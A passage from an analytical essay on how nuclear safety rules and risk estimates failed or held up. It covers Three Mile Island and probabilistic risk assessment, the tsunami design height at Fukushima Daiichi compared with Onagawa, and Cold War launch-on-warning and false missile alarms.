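The strongest defence of the old rules is that very little radioactivity escaped. Regulators had required a thick concrete building around the reactor, strong enough to contain the steam from a large pipe break. On the afternoon of the accident, hydrogen from the damaged fuel burned inside the building and raised the pressure by about 1.9 bar, well below the design limit of about 4.1 bar. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* states that the releases had no detectable health effects on workers or the public. The accident still destroyed a reactor that had been in commercial operation for only three months, and the cleanup cost about $1 billion.

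This is good evidence that a generous margin can protect against events nobody specifically planned for. The Kemeny Commission thought the building would probably have prevented a large release even if much more of the fuel had melted. But some of the building's other features suited only a large break. The pipes leading out of it closed automatically when the pressure inside rose by about 0.3 bar, which a large break would have caused almost immediately. At Three Mile Island, the pressure took nearly four hours to rise that much. Closing the pipes sooner might not have made much difference, because most of the radioactive gas escaped through a system that the operators kept using to manage the reactor's water.

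### Adding probabilities to the rules

The accident also revived interest in probabilistic risk assessment, the method Rasmussen's team had used. Analysts begin with a failure, such as a leak, and draw an event tree, which branches according to whether each safety system works. To estimate the chance that a system fails, they use a fault tree, which traces the failure back to pumps, valves and human mistakes. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives its frequency.

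The study estimated one large break in 10,000 reactor-years and one small leak in 1,000. If the emergency cooling equipment failed once in every 1,000 times it was needed, and operators wrongly turned it off in one of every 100 small leaks, large breaks would melt fuel about once in 10 million reactor-years and small leaks about once in 91,000. Small leaks would therefore melt fuel about 110 times as often, although a bounding analysis would concentrate on the large break. An analysis that left out operator error would estimate that small leaks melt fuel once in a million reactor-years, which is 11 times too low.

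The method's main weakness is that an analysis can leave something out. According to Bartel, a contractor in the 1960s estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident at between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion per year, and the estimate was so low largely because the contractor could not account for failures with a common cause. If two valves are each wrongly closed 1% of the time and the errors are independent, both will be closed only once in 10,000 times. But if the same worker closes both for a test and forgets to reopen them, the rate could be closer to once in 100. The two closed valves at Three Mile Island were a failure of this kind.

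Rasmussen's estimate is hard to check against a single accident. American reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by March 1979, so a meltdown rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year implies about a 2% chance of a meltdown by then. The study said its probabilities could be off by a factor of five, which would raise the chance to up to 10%. The accident was therefore surprising, but it did not refute the study. The Kemeny Commission argued that the study's much higher probability for small leaks should have led the industry to expect an accident like this one.

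The bounding method does not depend on such uncertain numbers, and inspectors can check whether a plant meets a fixed requirement. But it gives little guidance on which accidents deserve the most attention, and it can miss accidents in which several small failures combine. In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC called for wider use of probabilistic assessment to complement the bounding method, and it kept the requirement for several independent layers of protection.

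The NRC did not always act quickly on the risks it found. Bartel notes that WASH-1400 had also identified a complete loss of alternating-current power as an important danger. The NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988, 13 years after the study and 23 years before a tsunami caused such a blackout at Fukushima Daiichi.

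## Wrong size: the tsunami limit at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast and cut off nearly all its electricity. The fuel in three reactors melted, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared only for a tsunami less than half as high. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), which drew on about 180 experts from 42 countries, traces how TEPCO arrived at that limit.

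### Setting a limit from past waves

Engineers designing a coastal plant need a design height, the highest water level that the plant must withstand. In the 1960s, the usual international practice was to assume an earthquake stronger than the worst in the region's historical record, as close to the site as possible. The added strength was meant to compensate for a short record.

Engineers describe how rare an event is by its return period, the average time between events of that size. A wave with a return period of 1,000 years has a 1-in-1,000 chance of arriving in any year. Over a plant's 40-year life, the chance that it arrives at least once is

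1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 3.9%

Japan had 17 nuclear plants, all on the coast. If each had independently run the same risk for 40 years, the chance of such a wave hitting at least one of them would have been about 49%.

Suppose that the engineers have 400 years of written records. The chance that the 1,000-year wave is missing from them is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67%, so engineers who design for the largest wave on record will probably leave it out. Nor are 400 years without a large wave strong evidence that such waves are as rare as once in 1,000 years, because a wave that comes every 134 years on average would still have a 5% chance of not occurring in that time.

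TEPCO had even less evidence, with no tsunami records for the site and no sign of large earthquakes directly offshore. It chose 3.1 metres, the height that a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. The Chilean earthquake was one of the largest ever known, and Alaska had a comparable one in 1964. Both happened on the same kind of plate boundary as the Japan Trench, which runs past Fukushima, but TEPCO did not plan for a similar earthquake there. The company was not defying expert opinion, because Japanese seismologists had not agreed that one was possible.

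From the late 1980s, geologists found sand far inland on the plain around Sendai, north of the plant, left by a tsunami that flooded the area in 869. The American Nuclear Society's *Comparison of the Earthquake and Tsunami to Design Basis in Japan* points out that designers had not used data from about a thousand years ago. They could hardly have used such data in the 1960s, but it was available by the 2000s.

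### From 3.1 to 15.7 metres

TEPCO revised its estimate several times, although Japanese rules did not require it to.

| Year | Highest expected tsunami | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | The 1960 wave from Chile | Main buildings of the first four reactors on ground 10 m above sea level, seawater pumps much lower |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | A new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, using past local earthquakes | Small changes to the pumps |
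| 2008 | 15.7 m | A trial calculation for a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima | A request for further study |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | The 2002 method with newer seabed and tide data | Higher pump motors |

The 2008 calculation instead assumed, as a government research body had said in 2002, that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the trench, including stretches with no record of one. TEPCO's engineers applied this to the stretch off Fukushima and got a 15.7-metre wave, which would flood the main buildings. They took the result to Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, who decided in July 2008 to ask the civil engineers' society to review the method. The review was still under way in March 2011. TEPCO gave the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), four days before the tsunami.

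Asking for a review was defensible, because experts disputed the forecast and no past local event supported it. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Muto and another former executive in March 2025, after lower courts had found the forecast too uncertain to oblige them to shut the plant. But TEPCO could have taken interim measures short of a shutdown while the experts deliberated. The IAEA criticises it for not doing so, and NISA for not pressing it to act.

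A seawall would reportedly have cost tens of billions of yen and taken about four years to build. Official estimates put the cost of the accident at about 23 trillion yen, so a 50-billion-yen wall would have been worth building even if it had reduced the chance of such an accident by only about 0.2 percentage points. However, a wall begun in the summer of 2008 would not have been ready by March 2011, so only quicker measures could have helped, such as watertight doors or a spare generator on higher ground.

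### How the plant lost its power

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 2.46 p.m. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and when the outside power lines failed, the plant's diesel generators started. The shaking was stronger than the designers had planned for, but the IAEA found no sign that it had damaged the main safety equipment. TEPCO's scenario was therefore wrong about the earthquake as well as the wave, but the error about the earthquake mattered much less because Japanese engineers had included generous margins against shaking.

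The plant had no comparable margin against water. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, the largest wave rose to roughly 15 metres at the site and flooded the ground around the first four reactors. Most of their generators were in basements, which flooded. Two others were high enough to survive, but the switchboards that distributed their power were under water. The wave also wrecked the seawater pumps that carried heat away. One generator at reactor 6 kept working, and the operators used it to save reactors 5 and 6.

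Nuclear engineers rely on "defence in depth", several layers of protection, so that if one fails the next will hold. The flood disabled the equipment for normal operation, the equipment for correcting faults and the emergency systems at the same time. It also disabled most of the batteries, so the gauges lost power and operators had to connect car batteries to read some of them. Pumps driven by the reactors' own steam kept the fuel cool for about three days at reactor 2 and a day and a half at reactor 3.

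The plans assumed that crews would restore power quickly. Under Japanese design guidance from 1990, designers did not need to consider a long blackout, because crews could be expected to repair the power lines or the generators. Regulators took a short blackout to mean about half an hour. The assumption fitted experience, since Japan's grid was very reliable and each reactor had at least two generators. But the guidance treated the breakdown and the repair as independent, when an earthquake that brings down power lines can also block the roads that repair crews need. TEPCO sent generator trucks, but they got stuck in traffic and on damaged roads. On 12 March, workers had just connected one when hydrogen exploded in reactor 1's building and damaged the cables.

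The American blackout rule of 1988 was stricter, but it typically required plants to cope for only four or eight hours. Fukushima Daiichi was without outside power for more than a week.

Some preparations for a different event did help. After an earthquake damaged TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007, the company gave Fukushima Daiichi fire engines and an earthquake-resistant emergency building, which was finished in 2010. Staff ran the response from that building and used fire engines to pump water into the reactors.

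### Onagawa's higher ground

The Onagawa plant, about 120 km to the north, was the nuclear station closest to the epicentre (Dalton, 2012, *Onagawa 'Remarkably Undamaged' By Earthquake, Says IAEA*). Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had started from almost the same estimate as TEPCO, a tsunami of about 3 metres. But it built the plant 14.7 metres above the sea and kept checking that height as estimates rose (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2014). At Fukushima, TEPCO dug 25 metres off a natural 35-metre bluff in 1967 to save money and make it easier to bring in equipment.

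The wave at Onagawa was about 13 metres high, and the earthquake had lowered the ground by about a metre, so the water stopped less than a metre below the plant's ground level. Some water got in through a seawater pit and disabled part of one reactor's backup cooling. But one outside power line survived, and all three reactors shut down safely. IAEA experts who visited in 2012 found the structures "remarkably undamaged".

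Tohoku Electric's original scenario was about as wrong as TEPCO's, but Tohoku trusted its scenario less. Onagawa is good evidence for building in a large margin, but the plant was also lucky, since nobody in the 1960s could have known that the site had to be higher than 12 metres or that 15 would be enough.

### Regulatory capture or a bad estimate

Japan's parliament, the National Diet, set up its own commission, NAIIC, with the power to demand documents. Its 2012 report, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The commission thought the root causes lay in organisations and regulation rather than in any individual's competence. It described regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The regulator,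 NISA, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In the early 1990s, another safety body had asked the power companies to explain why regulators need not worry about long blackouts. According to the commission, NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all power.

The IAEA gives more weight to the belief, shared by companies, regulators and the government, that Japanese plants were too safe for such an accident. It also found that responsibilities were split among several bodies and that the regulator had weak inspection powers, but it does not allege collusion. That omission is not strong evidence against collusion, because the IAEA answers to its member governments and Japan helped pay for the study. The two investigations also disagree about the earthquake. NAIIC could not rule out that the shaking had caused a small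 leak in reactor 1.

Regulatory capture cannot be the whole explanation, since Onagawa had the same regulator. It explains the later years better than the earlier ones. Until about 2002, TEPCO's main mistake was to rely on a poor historical record, which many engineers would have accepted at the time. By 2008 its own staff had calculated nearly the right tsunami height, but managers and regulators were unwilling to act on an uncertain number.

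It is harder to say whether acting would have prevented the accident. When residents sued the Japanese government, the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that a seawall built to the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the real tsunami, which was larger and came over a wider stretch of the site. One judge dissented, arguing that the authorities should also have required watertight buildings. Events at the Tokai Daini plant, further south, support the dissent. Its owner had recently raised the wall around its seawater pumps to 6.1 metres because of a new local forecast. The tsunami there reached about 5.4 metres, above the old wall. Workers had not finished sealing the enclosure and one pump flooded, but the others kept two of the plant's three emergency generators running.

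### Portable pumps and generators

In 2002, nine years before the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered American plant owners to prepare for the loss of any large area of a plant to explosions or fire. It had worried since the attacks of 11 September 2001 about an airliner hitting a reactor, and nobody could predict which part of the plant would be destroyed. Plants bought portable pumps and wrote instructions for cooling the fuel with whatever still worked. NISA learned of these measures but did not pass them on to Japanese companies, and NAIIC concluded that the accident might have been preventable if TEPCO had adopted them.

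In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a natural disaster that exceeded their design limits. The industry's answer was a programme called FLEX, which works in three stages:

1. For the first hours, operators rely on installed equipment such as steam-driven pumps, and switch off whatever they can to make the batteries last.
2. Crews then bring out portable pumps and generators stored on site and attach them to fittings in more than one part of the plant.
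3. Depots in Memphis and Phoenix send larger equipment, which should start to arrive within 24 hours.

The crews do not need to know why the power failed, just as operators using symptom-based procedures do not need to know which pipe has broken. The NRC turned the order into a permanent rule in 2019, and eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* gives the text in force in July 2026. If a plant loses all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water, it must be able to cool the reactor and the used fuel and protect the containment building, at every reactor on the site. It must also be able to keep doing so indefinitely with outside help. The same rule now includes the requirements on explosions and fire.

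FLEX is still built around a scenario, though a much broader one than a wave of a given height. The rule specifies a loss of alternating current, but most of Fukushima Daiichi's batteries failed too. Industry guidance partly covers the loss of batteries, with instructions for running pumps by hand and reading instruments with portable meters.

A more serious doubt concerns where the equipment is stored. Owners must give it reasonable protection only against hazards as large as those in the plant's original design, so a flood that overwhelms the plant could, in principle, also overwhelm the pumps meant to rescue it. The NRC's staff had wanted owners to use the higher flood and earthquake estimates that they had recalculated after Fukushima. At most American plants, at least one of the new flood estimates exceeded the original design. The NRC's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis* records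 that the commissioners removed this requirement, along with one for regular drills. They approved the rule by three votes to two. Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule* reports that the two dissenters, Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns, thought it left out key elements. The majority held that the NRC could deal with the new estimates plant by plant and order changes where they were justified. That costs less than a general rule, but it leaves a known hazard unaddressed until somebody decides whether to act, as happened with TEPCO's calculation.

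The industry usually estimates that its improvements after Fukushima cost about $4 billion, or roughly $40 million per reactor. No American plant has yet used FLEX in a Fukushima-scale disaster, so the evidence that it works comes mostly from inspections and exercises. An exercise in which a crew drags a pump across a dry car park in daylight does not show that the crew could do it at night through wreckage.

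### The rules in 2025 and 2026

President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of US reactor regulation in May 2025, and that December the NRC proposed letting several rules expire, including one on assessing aircraft impacts, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*. In July 2026 the NRC proposed defining design-basis and beyond-design-basis events by how often they are likely to happen. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes the aim as a focus on "credible, realistic risks", with lighter treatment for rarer events. The NRC expects to issue the final rule in December 2026, according to its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026).

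Such categories could direct money towards more likely accidents. For natural hazards, though, they depend on how often an event occurs, which can't be determined from a short record. If a flood's true return period is 1,000 years but the estimate is 10,000, the flood may be put in a category with weaker protection. The NRC would partly guard against this by requiring designers who use realistic rather than conservative calculations to examine the main uncertainties and any "cliff-edge" effects, such as the sudden damage when water rises just above the floor of a generator room. A second proposal, in September 2026, would scale earthquake design requirements according to risk (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

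Japan replaced NISA with a more independent regulator in September 2012, and new rules took effect in 2013. The new rules require owners to recalculate their earthquake and tsunami hazards, apply the results to existing reactors, and prepare for accidents beyond the design limit. Onagawa now has a seawall 29 metres above sea level, and one of its reactors restarted in 2024. Since June 2025, some of the time reactors spent shut down no longer counts towards their 60-year operating limit, so they can stay in service for longer than 60 years. The regulator must review them after 30 years and at least every ten years after that.

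These reviews still depend on the owners to report data honestly. In January 2026, Chubu Electric disclosed that it might have selected earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant in a way that understated the likely shaking, and the regulator suspended its review of the plant.

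## Wrong kind of error: nuclear warning systems and false alarms

A nuclear warning system is harder to make safe than a seawall. A seawall that is too high does little harm beyond wasting money, but a government that tries too hard not to miss an attack may start a war over a false alarm. Throughout the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both had to guard against missing a real attack and against responding to a false alarm. From 1979 the American war plan included an option to launch missiles within minutes of a warning, which made them harder for an enemy to destroy on the ground but left less time to check whether the alarm was false.

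### Launching before the warheads land

American planners feared a disarming first strike, a surprise attack on the country's nuclear weapons. About 1,000 Minuteman missiles stood in fixed underground silos, and by the 1970s Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to threaten them. The United States could "ride out" such an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, or it could launch the missiles while the Soviet warheads were still in the air. Planners called the second option launch on warning or launch under attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both terms as launching after an attack is detected and before the first impact.

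A missile fired from the Soviet Union takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Satellites detect the heat of its engine soon after launch, and radars detect the missile itself several minutes later. Officers then must judge whether the attack is real, the president must decide how to respond, and crews must receive and check the order. Analysts at RAND estimated in 1975 that American missiles would need about seven minutes after the president's decision to reach a high altitude. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide. Submarines could fire from much closer. In 1981 Pentagon analysts studied an attack that left three and a half minutes between the first submarine missile and strikes on American command centres, and found no combination of systems and procedures that was fast enough.

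*The "Launch on Warning" Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (National Security Archive, 2019) shows that many officials disliked launch on warning. In 1969 a White House analyst noted that half the initial reports from one type of radar were false. Paul Nitze, a hawkish arms negotiator, thought the strategy would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. A 1978 Pentagon study concluded that a president could decide in a few minutes but should not have to. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, supported the option as a deterrent, because Soviet planners would be less tempted to attack silos that might be empty when their warheads arrived. Launch on warning entered the war plan on 1 October 1979.

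Two days later, at 4 a.m., the Pentagon's command centre telephoned William Odom, an army colonel on the White House staff. A radar on the West Coast had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile, which would land in the sea off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, described wondering how to use the four or five minutes that remained. The duty officer considered calling the defense secretary but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track. The radar had detected an old rocket falling out of orbit. Odom soon recommended removing launch under attack from the plan. He thought the warning system was not good enough, and pointed out that many of the missiles launched would hit silos the Soviets had already emptied. His memo probably went no further than his boss.

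According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), Soviet leaders in the late 1960s instead rejected launch on warning and planned to retaliate after absorbing an attack. This was partly because their radars could not detect missiles early enough. If an alarm seemed serious, they could issue a "preliminary command", which switched on the channels for a launch order but did not launch any missiles. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a launch. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer and leading critic of fast launch, believed that the Soviets later came to rely on launch on warning (National Security Archive, 2019). Few Soviet documents are available to settle the question.

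### How likely an alarm is to be real

Even a very good warning system produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that the chance of an attack is 1% a year, that the system never misses one, and that it also produces five serious false alarms a year. Over a century it would raise about 500 false alarms and one real one:

chance that an alarm is real = 0.01 / (0.01 + 5) ≈ 0.2%

An officer who knew nothing else could dismiss every alarm and be right 99.8% of the time.

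Now take one week of a severe crisis, in which the chance of an attack is 10%. The chance of a false alarm that week is also about 10%, which is the same as in any other week, since five a year is roughly one every ten weeks. The calculation becomes

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10) = 50%

The equipment is as reliable as before, but an alarm that officers could safely have doubted a month earlier now has an even chance of being real. A crisis may also make false alarms more common, because both sides move forces and put them on alert.

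A 50% chance of attack is still a poor reason to launch. The river town could evacuate at a 1% chance of a flood because a needless evacuation did much less harm than being caught by the flood, but for a president, acting on a false alarm is the worse mistake. It starts a nuclear war, while waiting through a real attack means losing most of the missiles in silos, with submarines at sea still able to retaliate. If the mistaken launch is 99 times as bad as losing those missiles, the president should wait unless the chance that the attack is real exceeds 99%. The argument is weaker if the attack might also kill the president or cut communications with the submarines, so hardening the command system can do as much to prevent a mistaken launch as improving the sensors.

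A second sensor makes alarms much more reliable. Suppose a radar always detects a real attack and wrongly confirms only one in 1,000 false satellite alarms. An alarm from both is then about 99.9% likely to be real in the crisis week and about 67% likely in an ordinary one. These figures hold only if the two sensors fail independently. The radar also needs several minutes to detect anything, so a fast launch means deciding before this better evidence arrives.

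### Four false alarms

After a series of alarms in 1979 and 1980, the US Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members to investigate. Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that officers assessed possible attacks in up to three stages of conference call, and they counted how often officers had used each stage.

| Type of conference | Who joined | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
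|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers as well | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior leaders, including the president | 0 | 0 |

Most of the routine calls concerned natural sources of heat that resembled a missile, or changes to the sensors. Only four alarms in 18 months reached the second stage, so a figure of five serious alarms a year is a little high but not unreasonable. One was the falling rocket that woke Odom, and another was a Soviet training launch in March 1980. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) recorded that the area one of the missiles might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The other two alarms began in the American warning system's computers.

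On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command centres showed a mass Soviet attack. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that ran the warning centre in Colorado, sent up ten fighters, and the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war took off without him. The press reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. But according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), staff were testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation reached the live displays through a fault that nobody could later reproduce.

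Satellite and radar checks showed that no missiles were coming. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought the alarm very probably false almost from the start. But a later National Security Archive posting reports that, eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the officers had an obvious reason to prefer their own version.

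The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at 2.26 a.m., when a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack, but bomber crews still ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the other centres test messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip changed some of them to twos. NORAD could not see the false numbers because it had no display of what it was sending. Three days later it ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the crews had to start their engines again.

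Gates tells a more alarming story about one of these nights. Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report 250 incoming missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other systems showed nothing. The Archive dated this call to November 1979, but that alarm happened mid-morning. The nighttime call and the repeated twos in the missile counts fit June 1980 better. If so, the president's adviser was preparing for nuclear war during an alarm that the duty officers had doubted from the start.

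On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had entered service only nine months earlier reported several missiles coming from the United States. Since 1981 the KGB's main objective had been "not to miss" Western preparations for a nuclear strike, according to its chairman, Yuri Andropov, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* (2018). The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false because an American attack would have involved far more missiles, an attack out of nowhere was unlikely, and the new system was unreliable. Investigators reportedly found that the system's software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

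Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig thinks this is exaggerated, because other command posts would probably have recognised the mistake, and they could at most have prompted a preliminary command. This argument is persuasive about the procedures, but it is weaker evidence about what frightened leaders would have done if the officer on duty had told them the attack was real.

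On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a large rocket that scientists had launched from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar's operators. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for authorising a launch, to talk to his commanders. Podvig doubts this. No knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin a day later. The incident is still a good example of how a simple precaution can fail if a warning doesn't reach the people who need it.

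### Whether the cross-checks prove the system safe

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that such organisations cannot avoid serious accidents indefinitely. He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small failures in a system with many interacting parts combine in ways nobody expects. If one step also follows quickly from another, people have no time to intervene. Adding safety devices can increase the danger by adding complexity and making people overconfident. Sagan also thought that military organisations learned poorly from near misses, because blaming a cheap chip was easier than blaming the design that let it raise a false alarm.

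The book's most worrying examples come from the Cuban missile crisis. On the morning of 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Someone had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon. NORAD learned that the report was false when nothing exploded. During such a crisis, the rarity of real attacks gives little reassurance that an alarm is false.

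The usual reply is that people caught every false alarm. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because trained staff had correctly judged the data within minutes. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study Congress requested from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) make the same point about all past alarms, none of which reached the stage where a president was asked to decide. They add that American rules require two sensors using different physical principles to agree, and that even a president who believed a false warning would seldom have good reason to launch.

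This record is weaker evidence than it looks. No real attack ever came, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without checking would have had the same perfect record. The record therefore can't show how well staff distinguish real attacks from false alarms. Most of the alarms also came in fairly calm periods. Even if all 147 possible threats in the Senate's count were fair tests, a perfect record would be statistically consistent with a failure rate of up to 2%.

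Chambers and colleagues still recommend keeping the ability to launch quickly because they think it helps deter an attack. If it lowers the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 0.9%, and a mistaken launch is as bad as an attack, then it is worth keeping only if it causes a mistaken launch less than once in 1,000 years. With five serious alarms a year, staff would have to judge at least 4,999 out of every 5,000 correctly. Nobody can measure the deterrent effect or the error rate nearly this precisely, so much of the disagreement depends on whether people find the deterrent effect or the risk of a mistake easier to believe in.

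The two sides also disagree about how freely a president could choose. Chambers and colleagues stress that the president can always wait. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, argues that plans and procedures built for speed could "steamroll" a president into giving the order. Both may be right, since a president could be legally free to wait and still find it very hard when the process is designed for a quick answer.

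### What planners had foreseen

Cold War planners thought about false alarms as well as missed attacks. They had known about false alarms since at least 1960, when a new radar in Greenland registered the rising moon as a Soviet attack. They built three kinds of protection against accidental war, though only one dealt directly with false alarms.

Permissive action links are locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code from higher command. President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. They protect well against a thief or a rogue officer, but not against a president who sends out the code because of a false alarm. Washington and Moscow set up a teletype hotline in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban crisis. It could help leaders explain an accident or end a crisis, but writing, sending and translating a message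 might take longer than the few minutes available during an alarm. The requirement for two types of sensor suited the problem best, and it probably did more than anything else to show that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 were false.

More narrowly, planners misjudged where false alarms would come from. In the 1970s, analysts at the defence company McDonnell Douglas studied launch on warning and called the chance of two different systems giving matching false alarms "infinitesimal". They were thinking about sensors, but in November 1979 and June 1980 the sensors worked properly and the false alarms came from the computers and communications behind them. A simulated attack could produce matching warnings on many screens, however independent the sensors were.

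Lack of money and poor management also contributed. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing software, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. After the alarms, it got an entire test site. Hart and Goldwater found that officials approved the site in under two months instead of the usual 12 to 18, which suggests that the earlier obstacle was priority rather than cost. The Air Force had also divided management of the warning system among several commands, and had to buy the system's computers under the same rules as payroll computers. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* reported that the required standard military computers were inadequate for the job.

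The specific repairs were sensible. NORAD changed its test messages so they no longer looked like an attack, and installed a display of what it was sending. SAC had told its duty officer to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack. That trigger was almost as automatic as those that governments tied to WHO's pandemic phases in 2009. Under new instructions, the officer would usually compare NORAD's data with data straight from the sensors before alerting the crews. Other work took longer. In September 1985 the system still had incompatible computers, and its central command post was still waiting for an uninterruptible power supply (GAO, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, 1985).

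Reducing false alarms also helps prevent the opposite error, missing a real attack. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter, Brown worried that repeated false alarms might cause staff to ignore a real one. The controllers had handled the bad data well, but Hart and Goldwater asked whether they could have recognised a real attack that arrived at the same time, which nobody had tested.

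### Hotlines, notifications and a centre that never opened

An alarm in one country can frighten the other, whose forces may notice bombers starting their engines. Under the accidents agreement of September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about an accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. They also agreed to report unidentified objects detected by their warning systems if the detection could create a risk of nuclear war, and to announce some missile tests in advance. The same month, they agreed to add satellite links to the hotline. A further protocol on emergency messages took effect in March 1977 and apparently stayed secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

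These agreements did not guarantee useful communication. Five days after the November 1979 alarm, once American newspapers had reported it, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a message calling such errors "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials did not reply until 4 December, when they called the message "inaccurate and unacceptable". A senior State Department adviser on Soviet policy thought the reply's wording was insulting and the Soviet concern was reasonable.

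In 1987 the two governments agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres, offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange routine notices around the clock. In 1988 they agreed to announce all launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead. These notices probably prevent more false alarms than the hotline does, because an officer who expects a launch has less reason to fear it. The Norwegian rocket showed the remaining weakness, and Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

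A joint warning centre would have gone further. For a few weeks around New Year 2000, Russian officers sat beside Americans in Colorado and watched the same warning data, in case computers failed when the date changed. That June, Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to create a permanent centre in Moscow. It would have let each side check its warnings against data from sensors it did not own, which is close to the independent check that the base-rate calculation shows is needed. The centre never opened. The two governments first argued over taxes and legal liability, and later their relations broke down.

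The risk reduction centres have lasted longer. Russia stopped sending notices under the New START arms treaty in 2023 but said it would continue to announce missile launches under the 1988 agreement. In November 2024 it used the risk reduction channel to warn the United States shortly before firing a new type of missile at Ukraine. New START expired in February 2026, ending its system of notices and inspections. The 1988 agreement does not depend on the treaty, but there is little public information on how well the centres now work.

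The United States and Russia both still keep the option of a fast launch. American policy is not to rely on it. Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama both criticised the posture as candidates or in office, but neither ended it. Russia's published 2020 doctrine allows a nuclear response to reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig cautions that such statements may be meant mainly to keep an attacker guessing. Russia also seems to have fewer satellites to check an alarm. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project counted four working early-warning satellites in January 2024 and apparently only three in 2025.

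## Adapting after a surprise: the Soviet collapse and Cooperative Threat Reduction

The United States built its Cold War nuclear forces, warning systems and arms treaties around one scenario, an attack by a strong Soviet government. In December 1991 the Soviet Union broke up. It left about 30,000 nuclear weapons, 2,500 long-range missiles and bombers, and at least 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1996). American officials now had to worry that the new governments were too weak to guard these weapons, or that some would keep them. American missiles could not deter an unpaid guard from selling a warhead. Congress responded with Cooperative Threat Reduction, a programme that paid to secure and destroy a former enemy's weapons.

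### What people had foreseen

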